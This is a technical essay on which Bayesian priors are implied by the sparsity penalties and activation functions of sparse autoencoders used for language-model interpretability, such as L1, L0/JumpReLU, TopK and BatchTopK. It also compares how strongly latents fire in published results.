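*Bayesian l0 Regularized Least Squares* (Polson and Sun, 2017) derives the same expression for linear regression, but its final λ is half as large because it also halves the squared error. The penalty is positive only if each latent is more likely to be off than on (w < 1/2).

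If 50 of 16,384 latents are active, w is 0.31 per cent and λ is 11.6σ². If the latents' directions are perpendicular and have unit length, dropping a latent with observation y adds y² to the squared error and removes λ from the penalty. Keeping the latent therefore gives a lower total loss when y exceeds √λ, or 3.4σ.

The threshold depends only weakly on the expected number of active latents. It would be 3.8σ with 10 active and 3.2σ with 100. For a dictionary of about a million latents with 50 active, λ would be 19.9σ² and the threshold would be 4.5σ.

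Converting λ back to a count of active latents is much less reliable, because the noise variance σ² appears inside an exponential. Suppose a researcher sets λ to 11.6, believing that σ² is 1. The same penalty implies 0.15 active latents per token if σ² is really 0.5, and 859 if σ² is 2.

### Why the constant is not unique

The formula for λ comes from finding the most probable combination of switches and sizes. In that calculation, even a latent that is off has a size, and its most probable size is zero. The height of the slab therefore cancels when we compare the latent being on with it being off.

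A prior written directly on z has no such cancellation. It puts a lump of probability at zero and a density everywhere else, and comparing the two brings in the slab's height. The penalty becomes

2σ² log((1 − w)ψ√(2π)/w)

where π is the usual constant. This expression changes with the units of z and grows without limit as the slab widens. With σ = 1 and ψ = 10, it is 18.0 instead of 11.6.

A third approach averages over the possible sizes of an active latent instead of choosing the most probable one. With the same slab, a latent is then more likely to be on than off once the observation exceeds about 4.0σ, compared with 3.4σ for the joint mode. All three calculations use the same 0.31 per cent, so a firing rate inferred from λ is hard to interpret unless the researcher also gives the parametrisation.

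### How training sets a JumpReLU threshold

The L0 penalty is hard to train with because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't move it past any pre-activation, so the loss stays the same and its gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the loss averaged over all activations changes smoothly with the threshold. They estimate the gradient of this average from the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold.

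Training settles when, for pre-activations right at the threshold, the average reconstruction benefit of keeping the latent equals λ. Their expression for the benefit, with perpendicular unit directions and an encoder that reads off each projection exactly, reduces to

2t(t − t/2) = t²

so t settles at √λ, the same threshold as the spike-and-slab calculation gives. In a real dictionary the directions overlap, and each latent ends up with its own threshold. The price λ is still the same for all of them, so the prior gives every latent the same expected firing rate.

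### TopK and BatchTopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty term and trained their autoencoders to minimise squared error alone. Their TopK activation function keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This lets a researcher choose the number of active latents directly and avoids the L1 penalty's shrinkage.

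A hard limit is a penalty that is zero for codes with at most k active latents and infinite for all others. Call the set of latents active on a token its support. The corresponding prior gives equal probability to every support of up to k latents and zero probability to larger ones. Its prior on the magnitudes is flat, which makes the whole prior improper. Replacing that flat prior with a wide slab would make it proper.

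In practice, "at most k" active latents means "exactly k". A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 327 times as many supports of size 50 as of size 49, so when k is 50, 99.7 per cent of the permitted supports contain exactly 50 latents. This is true for every token, whether it is a comma or part of dense legal prose.

Under TopK, each active latent also takes one of the 50 places, which lowers the probability that any other latent is active from 0.305 to 0.299 per cent. This reduction is the same for every other latent, however closely their meanings are related. Under an L0 prior, one latent being active doesn't change the probability for the others.

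*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shares the limit across a batch of tokens. With k = 50 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the method keeps the 204,800 largest pre-activations across the batch, so one token may use 20 latents and another 90. The prior is uniform over supports for the whole batch. For a single token, this implies a latent count with mean 50 and standard deviation about 7, almost exactly what independent switches with w = 0.31 per cent would produce. BatchTopK's prior is therefore much closer to L0's than to TopK's.

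The resemblance becomes stronger after training. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains that researchers convert a trained BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents, so that a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch. With perpendicular unit directions, the threshold τ corresponds to an L0 penalty of τ². The paper's title refers to a separate problem, the damage a badly chosen count can do to the learned directions.

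### Penalties with a target

JumpReLU SAEs can also have a target count. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the penalty

λ(‖z‖₀/k − 1)²

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active latents, and obtained SAEs whose average counts were close to the chosen k. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used a similar quadratic penalty for Google DeepMind's SAEs on the Gemma 3 models. As both papers write it, the penalty applies to each token. With a target of 50, a token with 30 active latents costs as much as one with 70. Ordinary L0 always favours fewer latents, whereas this penalty encodes a belief that counts cluster around k. It is also softer than TopK, since a token can exceed the target if the improvement in reconstruction is large enough.

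An older kind of penalty sets a target for each latent instead of each token. The sparse autoencoders in Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes had units with values between 0 and 1, and the penalty compared each unit's average value over the data, ρ̂, with a small target ρ such as 0.05:

KL(ρ‖ρ̂) = ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with probabilities ρ and ρ̂. It is zero when they match and goes to infinity as ρ̂ approaches 0, so a dead unit is very expensive. Exponentiating it with a minus sign and a weight c gives a factor proportional to

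ρ̂^(cρ) (1 − ρ̂)^(c(1−ρ))

which has the shape of a Beta density with its peak at ρ. Because the values are bounded, the prior is proper.

ρ is a target for a unit's average value, although people often describe it as a target firing rate. A unit that equals 1 on one token in twenty and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.05, and so does a unit that equals 0.05 on every token. If ρ is 0.05, the penalty is zero for both, even though the second unit isn't sparse. The formula also fails for ReLU latents because their averages can exceed 1.

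McDougall and colleagues revived the idea of controlling each latent's frequency by adding a second penalty, which applies only to latents that fire too often. An aggressive version of this penalty eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10 per cent of tokens, so their absence from those SAEs is not evidence that Gemma lacks features that common.

### Activation functions and sign

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that the activation function also encodes a prior. A classical sparse-coding algorithm starts with a code of zero, moves it in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, applies a function determined by the penalty, and repeats. Stopping after one step and replacing the dictionary in that step with learned weights gives an SAE encoder, with the penalty's function as its activation function. This function is a ReLU with a negative offset for L1, JumpReLU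 for L0, and TopK for a hard limit on the number of nonzero entries in the code.

An SAE's penalty and activation function need not match. Conerly and colleagues, for example, use JumpReLU with the tanh penalty. The penalty then determines how much each code adds to the loss, while the activation function determines which codes the encoder can produce. A JumpReLU encoder with a threshold of 2 can never output 1.5, even though the tanh penalty and a spike-and-slab prior both allow that value.

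All three functions, in their usual form, also rule out negative codes. This constraint is equivalent to an infinite penalty below zero, and it encodes the belief that a feature can be absent or present to some degree, but not present in reverse. It removes the negative half of both the Laplace prior and the Gaussian slab. The joint-mode formula for λ does not change, because halving the slab rescales its density by the same factor for every latent.

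Whether the belief is true depends on the feature. A latent for Arabic text, for example, has no obvious opposite. Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts have two sides, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment, and that a non-negative code has to split each concept between two latents pointing in opposite directions. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. In one of their examples, a single latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to anticorrelated features, using a function called Bi-Jump-ReLU.

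In tests on four models, AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU at the same sparsity. Zhu and colleagues also used the latents to steer Qwen3-4B towards safer answers. At one layer, AbsTopK scored 81.3 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 78.2 for TopK and 79.1 for JumpReLU, and it preserved slightly more of the model's general knowledge.

These results are only moderate evidence that features have signs. A signed dictionary of n directions offers the same choices as a non-negative dictionary of 2n directions arranged in opposite pairs, so we would expect the signed dictionary to have some advantage at equal size even if few features were two-sided. The JumpReLU comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues varied the sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand.

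### How close do these priors come to the horseshoe?

The log(1 + z²) penalty comes closest to the horseshoe in the tails. At λ = 2σ² it encodes a Cauchy prior, and both densities fall like 1/z², so both priors barely shrink large values. They differ in how they treat values near zero. *Generalized Double Pareto Shrinkage* (Armagan, Dunson and Lee, 2011) compares several priors through the shrinkage weight κ, which is 1 when the prior shrinks an observation all the way to zero. Near κ = 1, the horseshoe's density goes to infinity while the Cauchy's falls to zero, so the Cauchy prior does little to suppress noise.

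Their own proposal replaces z² with |z|. For λ = 4σ², the penalty log(1 + |z|) gives the density

1/(2(1 + |z|)²)

which has a sharp corner at zero like the Laplace and tails like the Cauchy. Its MAP estimate sets small observations to exactly zero and hardly shrinks large ones. Its density at κ = 1 is finite, which puts it between the Cauchy and the horseshoe.

L0's estimates are even closer to the horseshoe's. With τ set to the expected share of active latents, 50/16,384, the horseshoe goes from shrinking values strongly to leaving them nearly unchanged at about √(2 log(1/τ)) = 3.4 noise standard deviations, which is also the L0 threshold. The horseshoe makes this change gradually, while L0 makes it in one step.

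None of the penalties reproduces the horseshoe's local scales. In an SAE, a horseshoe prior would have a separate scale for every latent on every token, and inference would estimate these scales along with the codes. The losses above have no such variables and apply the same penalty curve to every latent on every token. JumpReLU's learned thresholds are not local scales either, because each latent has only one threshold for all tokens, and it sets a cut-off rather than describing how large the value might be.

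A Student-t or double Pareto prior can also be written with local scales, as Armagan and colleagues do, and its penalty comes from averaging those scales out. Averaging out the horseshoe's scales doesn't give a usable penalty, because the resulting density is infinite at zero. A horseshoe SAE would therefore need a different kind of inference, not just a new R(z).

### Which penalties are standard?

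By 2025 most new work had moved away from L1. *Sparse but Wrong* treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the two state-of-the-art designs. According to a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners choose BatchTopK because it is much easier to train. One reason, according to *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, is that reaching a particular sparsity with JumpReLU's ordinary L0 penalty takes a lot of tuning. Penalties that set a target number of active latents largely avoid this tuning.

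Large public releases have tended to use JumpReLU. McDougall and colleagues used it for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with targets between 10 and 150 active latents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with targets of 80 and 160. But Mencattini and colleagues (2026) still build their objective for image models around L1 terms.

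The usual prior has therefore changed since 2023. Penalties used to encode an exponential prior over latent magnitudes. They now encode almost no belief about magnitudes, but a much more explicit one about how many latents are active. Whether this fits language models better depends on the measured magnitudes and number of active latents.

The table assumes non-negative codes and, except where it mentions direction length, dictionary directions of unit length.

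| Penalty | Implied prior | Proper? | Magnitude | Firing rate and count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Exponential, mean 2σ²/λ | Yes | Constant pull towards zero | No exact zeros in the prior; rare latents must be weak |
| L1 weighted by direction length | Same exponential, on zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ | Yes | As L1 | As L1 |
| log(1 + z²) | Student-t, λ/σ² − 1 degrees of freedom | If λ > σ² | Pull fades like λ/z | No exact zeros, even in the MAP estimate without a ReLU |
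| Lp, 0 < p < 1 | exp(−λz^p/2σ²) | Yes | Pull fades more slowly | No exact zeros in the prior |
| tanh | Exponential near zero, then flat | No | Almost no pull on large values | Nearly fixed price per active latent |
| L0, with JumpReLU | Spike-and-slab with a very wide slab | Only if the slab is finite | Flat | Same rate w for every latent; independent switches |
| L0 with a target k | Weight depends on the count | Only with a finite slab | Flat | Counts cluster around k |
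| TopK | Uniform over supports of at most k | Only with a finite slab | Flat | Practically always k per token |
| BatchTopK | Uniform over supports for a batch | Only with a finite slab | Flat | Average of k; varies between tokens |
| KL towards ρ | Beta-shaped in a unit's average value | Yes, for values from 0 to 1 | Constrains only the average | Same average for every unit; no fixed count per token |

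## Is it legitimate to read a prior off a penalty?

Bayes' rule turns a prior into a penalty. The table above lists the priors we get by applying the rule in reverse to penalties that people use, perhaps without ever having considered those priors. Gribonval and Machart (2013), in *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, call this an erroneous "reverse reading". They accept the algebra but object to the inference, often drawn from it, that a penalised method works best on data distributed like the prior.

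### One penalty, two priors

A Bayesian estimate depends on a loss as well as a prior. The MAP estimate suits a loss that is the same for every wrong answer, while the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error. *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* (Gribonval, 2011) proved that under Gaussian noise, the posterior mean for any prior also minimises squared error on the data plus some penalty. The same penalty can therefore correspond to one prior if the estimate is read as MAP and to another if it is read as a posterior mean.

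The argument is short for a single value θ and an observation y with noise variance 1. The posterior mean z rises strictly with y, because its slope is the posterior variance, so each z comes from exactly one y. For z to minimise

½(y − z)² + φ(z)

the penalty must satisfy φ′(z) = y − z. Since y is a function of z, integrating this gives φ.

Suppose that θ is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. The posterior mean is tanh(y), so an observation of 0.5 gives 0.46 and an observation of 2 gives 0.96. The matching penalty, for z between −1 and 1, is

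φ(z) = z artanh(z) + ½ log(1 − z²) − z²/2

If we read φ as a MAP penalty, it implies a prior density proportional to exp(−φ(z)), which peaks at 0 and is only 18 per cent lower at −1 and 1. Under this reading, θ is spread almost evenly between −1 and 1, and 0 is its most likely value. But the prior we started from gives no probability to values strictly between −1 and 1.

Gribonval and Machart extended the theorem to x = Dz + noise, for any full-rank D. Each prior's posterior mean has one matching penalty, up to a constant, if D is square and invertible, but many if D has more columns than x has entries, as in an SAE. *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators* (2018) extends the result to some kinds of non-Gaussian noise.

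However, this argument doesn't supply an alternative prior for L1. Soft thresholding maps every observation within λ/2 of zero to zero, whereas a posterior mean maps different observations to different estimates, so no prior can make the L1 solution a posterior mean. Gribonval and Machart state this for invertible D, but they also prove that the posterior mean is one-to-one for overcomplete dictionaries, where L1 still gives a code of zero to every activation with a small enough norm. The same reasoning rules out L0 and any other penalty that sets a whole range of observations to zero. Gribonval's alternative reading applies only to certain smooth penalties, which most SAEs don't use.

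*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives the L1 objective from a different prior. In its model, a code's total strength follows an exponential distribution, and all divisions of that total among the latents are equally likely. Maximising the posterior over the total and the proportions gives squared error plus a multiple of the total, which equals the L1 norm for non-negative codes.

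The two priors are very different. For the same λ and σ², the usual reading gives each of 16,384 latents a mean of b, so their expected total is 16,384b, while the topic model gives an expected total of b. The latents are independent under the usual reading, but under the topic model every pair has a correlation of about one third because all latents share one total. Both priors lead to the same objective because the location of a posterior peak depends on the choice of coordinates, which is also why the L0 penalty had more than one formula for λ.

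In the NeurIPS reviews of *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, one reviewer objected that penalised least squares equals MAP estimation under exp(−φ), however one interprets it. Gribonval and Machart replied that a penalty implies an assumption about the data only in combination with a loss. I think both points stand. The equality is exact, but it doesn't establish what the person who chose the penalty believed.

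Burger and Lucka (2014), in *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors*, defend MAP estimates as proper Bayes estimators when the logarithm of the prior is concave. This condition holds for L1's exponential prior, but not for the priors behind L0, TopK, tanh or log(1 + z²).

### Laplace draws are not sparse

A more damaging objection is that a Laplace prior doesn't generate sparse codes. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2012) calculates how much of the energy (the sum of squares) lies outside the largest values in a long list of Laplace draws.

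The sign and the scale make no difference to the share, so take an exponential distribution with mean 1. A fraction κ of the draws exceeds t when exp(−t) = κ, which gives t = ln(1/κ). The energy above t, per draw, is

∫ₜ^∞ z² exp(−z) dz = exp(−t)(t² + 2t + 2)

and setting t = 0 gives a total of 2. Dividing one by the other, the largest fraction κ of draws holds a share of

κ(1 + ln(1/κ) + ½ ln²(1/κ))

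For the largest 50 of 16,384 draws, κ is 0.00305 and ln(1/κ) is 5.79, so their share of the energy is 0.00305 × 23.6, or about 7 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent takes about 5,400 latents, a third of the dictionary. Someone who trains an SAE hoping that 50 latents will account for most of an activation does not hold this prior.

Under a Cauchy prior, which corresponds to the log(1 + z²) penalty, the largest 50 of 16,384 draws typically hold more than 99 per cent of the energy. Yet the density is smooth at zero, and the MAP estimates contain no exact zeros. The L1 penalty does the reverse, producing sparse estimates from a prior with dense draws. Sparse estimates come from a corner or jump in the penalty at zero, while heavy tails in the prior concentrate most of the draws' energy in a few values.

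Gribonval and colleagues also showed that L1 does badly on Laplace data. They considered recovering N Laplace values from m noiseless random linear combinations, where m is smaller than N. Least squares picks the exact solution with the smallest sum of squares and usually makes every value non-zero. When m is below about 15 per cent of N, it has a lower expected squared error than any sparse method, including one that knows in advance where the largest values are.

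An SAE dictionary falls below that level once it has about seven directions per dimension. The comparison is rough, since learned directions aren't random and SAE codes are usually non-negative. Least squares also doesn't do well in absolute terms, because at 15 per cent its squared error is still 85 per cent of the energy.

The NeurIPS reviewer considered this test unfair because it uses squared error to judge an estimate designed for a different loss. That is a reasonable defence of MAP estimation, but it doesn't affect the 7 per cent figure, because that calculation doesn't use an estimator.

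L1 works in practice for other reasons. Its corner at zero favours codes with few non-zero values, and real data often have codes that a few large values approximate well. For exactly sparse lists without noise, L1's success depends on how many values are non-zero, not their sizes. Gribonval and colleagues proved that if the values come from a distribution with infinite variance, such as the Cauchy, L1's relative error goes to zero as the list grows, for any fixed ratio of m to N. L1 therefore works much better on Cauchy data than on Laplace data, even though the Laplace distribution is its supposed prior.

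Their work on photographs also shows why comparing a prior with a histogram can mislead. Small values dominate a histogram, but whether a sparse approximation works depends on the few large ones. When they fitted several distributions to the wavelet coefficients of image patches, one with fairly light tails matched the many small coefficients well at every resolution, but it fitted the full range of sizes increasingly badly at higher resolutions. A heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance did better.

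### A good mode in a bad posterior

The Laplace prior's full posterior is also much worse than its mode. *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors* (Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart, 2015) proves this for the simple problem y = θ + noise, with the usual soft threshold of about √(2 log n) for n values.

For 10,000 values, the usual threshold is 4.3, which corresponds to a Laplace scale of 0.23. If all the values are truly zero, noise rarely crosses the threshold, so the MAP estimate has an expected total squared error of about 0.015, compared with about 1,060 for a random draw from the posterior. Each observation provides little information about its own θ, so each posterior stays about as wide as the prior and adds roughly 0.1 to the draw's total error. The mode is at the corner at zero, so it does not reflect this width.

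A narrower prior would reduce the error on the zeros, but it would also erase nearly any real signal. Reducing the posterior's total error to 10 requires a scale of about 0.022, which raises the soft threshold to 45 times the noise's standard deviation. Castillo and colleagues trace the problem to this conflict and attribute the mode's good behaviour to its geometry, "not to the Bayesian connection".

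A draw from their own priors first fixes how many values are non-zero, then which ones, then how large they are. The sizes can have a wide distribution without making the zeros any less certain. If the prior penalises large numbers of non-zero values strongly enough, and the columns don't overlap too much, the full posterior converges at a near-optimal rate even when there are more unknowns than observations.

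An SAE returns a single code, so a poor posterior doesn't directly harm its reconstructions. A poor posterior would matter to a researcher who wanted error bars on a latent's value, because the Laplace prior would give intervals far too wide for most latents.

### How an SAE departs from MAP estimation

The derivation of the MAP estimate held the dictionary fixed, but training an SAE changes the dictionary too. Maximum likelihood would score a dictionary by averaging over all the codes that could have produced each activation. The SAE loss uses one code per activation, and training moves the directions so that those codes incur a smaller penalty. If the activation (1, 1) from the two-dimensional example is common, learning a diagonal direction lowers the L1 penalty, whether or not the model has a diagonal feature. Because the penalty influences which directions are learned, codes that resemble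 the prior are weak evidence for it.

The encoder is another departure. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-layer encoder cannot recover every sparse code from an overcomplete dictionary, even where an ideal method could, because its pre-activations span no more dimensions than the activation has. The theorem concerns recovery of all codes with up to K active latents, for K of at least 2, so an encoder might still do well on the codes that actually occur.

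Their experiments suggest that the gap also appears in trained models. They generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and trained each method without giving it the true codes or dictionary. Classical sparse coding, which optimises each code separately, produced codes that correlated with the true ones over 10 per cent more strongly than the SAE's did. Sparse coding stayed ahead in nearly every setting when they varied the numbers of features and dimensions.

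O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, with the same dictionary size and L1 weight.

| Method | Normalised squared error | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a one-layer encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 |
| Encoder with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps per batch | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring values below 10⁻⁵ |

All three methods nominally have the same prior, yet the number of active latents varies by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference comes from each method learning its own dictionary, and O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned the sparse coding method for this scale. Even so, an SAE's L0 clearly depends on more than its penalty.

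The encoder with a hidden layer also had the most interpretable latents, with a median automated score of 0.83 against about 0.6 for the other two. Bricken and colleagues had worried that a stronger encoder would find less meaningful features. This result goes against that, though O'Neill and colleagues could not explain why the improvement was so large. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which better inference methods could handle tens of millions of latents.

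Researchers also choose λ for reasons that have little to do with belief. They train SAEs with several values and keep one whose L0 and reconstruction error they like. Statisticians sometimes estimate a prior's scale from data, but they choose the scale that makes the data most probable, not one that gives 50 active latents. We therefore can't infer much from the chosen λ about how strong or common anyone expected features to be. The penalty's shape is more informative, because it stays the same at every λ.

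The improper priors in the table can't have generated the activations at all.

### What the penalty still decides

These objections count against the generative claim that codes in a language model follow the distribution exp(−λR(z)/2σ²). They don't apply to a weaker reading, in which the penalty ranks codes by R(z). If two codes reconstruct an activation equally well, the one with the smaller R(z) has the lower loss. A code with a larger R(z) has the lower loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ times the difference in R. This reading involves no noise variance or probabilities, so it applies equally to proper and improper priors.

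The ranking matters because the data leave the code largely undetermined. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, and the dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues trained have 16,896 directions. An exact reconstruction therefore imposes 768 equations on 16,896 unknowns, which leaves 16,128 dimensions of freedom. The penalty, the ban on negative codes and the encoder together determine which of the possible codes is used.

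A ranking of codes contains much less information than a probability distribution over them. Among codes that reconstruct equally well, the L1 norm and its square favor the same one. But treating the L1 norm as a negative log prior gives independent latents with exponential tails, while treating its square that way gives dependent latents with much lighter tails. Under both priors, and the topic model's, exchanging one latent for another at the same strength leaves the penalty unchanged. For example, a code that uses Paris and France gets the same penalty as one that uses Paris and tax law. So the penalty alone doesn't establish that L1 assumes independent latents, but under every reading, L1 doesn't penalize latents less for belonging together.

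The weaker statement is enough for most criticisms of SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues object that the loss doesn't penalize the code for an image patch when it fits badly with its neighbours. Lubana and colleagues make a similar objection about tokens. They phrase it in terms of priors, but the part about the loss requires only that the penalty is a sum over tokens. In both cases the ranking applies on average. Training compares whole encoders and dictionaries by their mean loss, so it can push codes in a predictable direction without finding the code with the lowest loss for each activation.

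A researcher needs the generative claim to simulate realistic activations, to put a probability on a latent being active, or to compare priors by how well they predict data. Measuring how strongly and how often features fire can test that claim. But a failed test wouldn't show that the SAE chose the wrong codes, since L1 recovers values drawn from a Cauchy distribution better than values drawn from a Laplace distribution, even though Laplace is the prior it corresponds to. To attribute a particular finding to a penalty, a researcher has to identify another code or dictionary that reconstructs the activations about as well but incurs a larger penalty.

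## How strongly do features fire when they are active?

Researchers cannot measure a feature's true strength directly in a language model. The nearest substitute is the value of an SAE latent, which the sparsity penalty has influenced. Soft thresholding leaves some active values close to zero, while JumpReLU outputs no values between zero and its threshold, regardless of the model's activations. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can therefore give different evidence about whether features fire weakly.

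Researchers can partly avoid this problem by keeping an SAE's choice of active latents and recomputing their values without a penalty, comparing several penalties on the same activations, or training with no sparsity penalty. They can also use labelled text to find a direction for a known concept, such as French, and project activations onto it. On French tokens, the projection is the feature's strength plus interference from other features, and projections on other tokens show how large that interference usually is. This method can also distort the values, because training a probe to separate French tokens from others pushes their projections apart. Gao and colleagues fitted probes for 61 labelled tasks, but on single latents, to check which concepts their SAEs had found. Published fits of exponential, log-normal or gamma curves to active values are hard to find, so most of the evidence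 on the distribution's shape is indirect.

### How much L1 shrinks the values

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, trained L1 SAEs on each layer of Pythia-70M. Their loss divides the squared error by the activation's dimension d, so the penalty subtracts λd/2 from each feature's value instead of λ/2. With d = 512 and λ = 0.002, it subtracts 0.51, so a feature weaker than this should disappear. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average only 84 to 89 per cent as long as the activations.

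Length is an imperfect measure of shrinkage, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE that misses some features gives reconstructions that are too short even if it has no bias. If an unbiased SAE left 20 per cent of the squared length unexplained, its reconstructions would still be only about 89 per cent as long as the activations. Their alternative is the number γ that minimises the average of

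‖x̂/γ − x‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction. An unbiased SAE has γ = 1, and a lower value means that stretching the reconstructions would bring them closer to the activations. On a one-layer language model, L1 SAEs had γ below 1, and it fell further as λ increased.

To test the activation values, Gao and colleagues froze the set of active latents on each token and searched for the non-negative values that minimised squared error. The values tended to rise in L1 SAEs, but moved less and in no consistent direction in TopK SAEs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions. Values rose by 22.5 per cent under L1 and fell by 0.05 per cent under TopK.

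### What the remedies assume instead

To correct this, Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, multiplied each latent's value by a learned factor, and retrained the decoder without the penalty. This lowered the squared error by 9 per cent and removed 24 per cent of the increase in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) caused by running the language model on reconstructions.

However, multiplying a latent's values by a single factor cannot undo a subtraction. Suppose the true values are 1 and 5, and L1 reduces each by 0.5, to 0.5 and 4.5. The factor with the lowest squared error is 1.12, which gives 0.56 and 5.05. The strong value is then nearly right, but the weak one is still 44 per cent too low. The exponential prior still determines which latents fire, because the encoder stays frozen.

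The learned factors were larger for weaker latents, as expected if the penalty subtracts a constant from each activation. They were also larger for latents that fired more often, which Wright and Sharkey's theory did not predict. Their theory models one feature at a time, so it may omit an effect of interference between features.

Gated SAEs split the encoder into a gate, which determines which latents are active, and a second part, which sets their values. The L1 penalty acts only on the gate, so active values get a flat slab, much as they do under L0 and TopK. This brought γ to about 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues share encoder weights between the two parts, which makes the design equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

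The L1 penalty apparently leads to worse feature directions as well as shrinkage. When Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues froze an L1 SAE's directions and corrected only its activation values, most of its disadvantage against Gated SAEs remained. Gao and colleagues found that refitting the values also closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK SAEs. In Bal's toy model, however, refitting closed 91 per cent of the L1 SAE's reconstruction gap, so toy models may exaggerate how much of L1's disadvantage comes from shrinkage.

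A more drastic change is to allow each latent only one strength when it is active, which gives the prior a slab of zero width. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* by setting every active value to 1. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The dictionary directions could have any length, so strength could differ between latents, but each latent had the same strength on every token where it was active.

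Making activations binary increased the language model's loss, so variation in strength carries some information. The average latent became easier to explain, but the advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted latents by how often they fired. The binary transcoder had learned some latents that fired very often and had no clear meaning. One fired on more than half of all tokens, while no latent in the continuous version fired on more than 10 per cent. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these frequent latents carry information that weak activations would otherwise hold.

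How strongly a feature fires may matter less in narrower settings. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies small circuits in language models whose weights are mostly zero. The circuits could often still do their tasks when each node's value was replaced with one of two levels, though the results were noisy.

### Where the active values lie

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that about 21 latents are active on a typical GPT-2 activation. The strongest accounts for about 49 per cent of the total latent norm and the second strongest for about 10 per cent.

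These figures allow a rough test of the exponential prior. If 21 values come from one exponential distribution, the expected share of the largest is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/21)/21

or 17 per cent. Dropping the first term of the sum gives the expected share of the second largest, 13 per cent. L1 shrinkage wouldn't change this prediction, at least without noise, because exponential values that exceed a threshold have the same exponential distribution once the threshold is subtracted. If the paper's norm is a sum of squares, the expected shares are roughly a third and just under a fifth. Either way, the measured values are much more concentrated in one latent than the prior predicts.

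The test is evidence against a single exponential distribution shared by all latents, which is the prior that corresponds to an L1 penalty with one λ. It doesn't rule out a separate exponential for each latent, with its own mean, because a few latents could fire much more strongly than the rest.

An autoencoder with no sparsity penalty can show how small values are distributed. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". Of 128,000 sampled values, 99 per cent were smaller than 0.00002, and the rest formed a long tail. The paper reports that this shape is typical of its latents. A tall peak with a long tail fits a horseshoe or a spike-and-slab prior with some noise better than it fits a single exponential. But a bilinear latent multiplies linear readings of the activation, which makes small values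 even smaller (two readings of 0.01 give 0.0001), so the peak would be less extreme in an ordinary SAE.

Many of the weak activations that SAEs report may not be weak instances of the feature. One of Quirke and colleagues' latents fires inside Python documentation strings when its activation is in the top 70% of its range, but its weakest activations come from unrelated contexts. Those could be interference, or a second feature that shares the latent. If so, removing them would leave a distribution further from zero than the one in the histogram.

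The gap between inactive and weakly active latents also seems to depend on the model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that fire on one input but not on another with the same meaning. In most of the Gemma SAEs, many of the latents that stopped firing had pre-activations close to zero, especially at the relevant noun, and few had negative ones. In Mistral-7B, nearly all had clearly negative pre-activations. A small change to a threshold could therefore add or remove many weak activations in those Gemma SAEs.

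Researchers who build artificial data for testing SAEs have already moved away from the exponential. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an active feature's strength is

ReLU(μ + σε)

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and each feature can have its own μ and σ. When μ is well above σ, the values cluster away from zero. This is a modelling choice rather than a measurement, but it means that SAEs can score well on the benchmark without their usual prior being right about real models.

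### Latents with two peaks

Some latents have a histogram of active values with two peaks. Gao and colleagues report, anecdotally, that their latents' distributions often have several peaks. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) deliberately included 5 two-peaked latents among the 205 in *ContextBench* because others had described them as particularly high quality. They cite Lee's *Prism* (2024), an essay about text-embedding models. Graham and colleagues picked their latents by hand, so this proportion doesn't show how common two peaks are.

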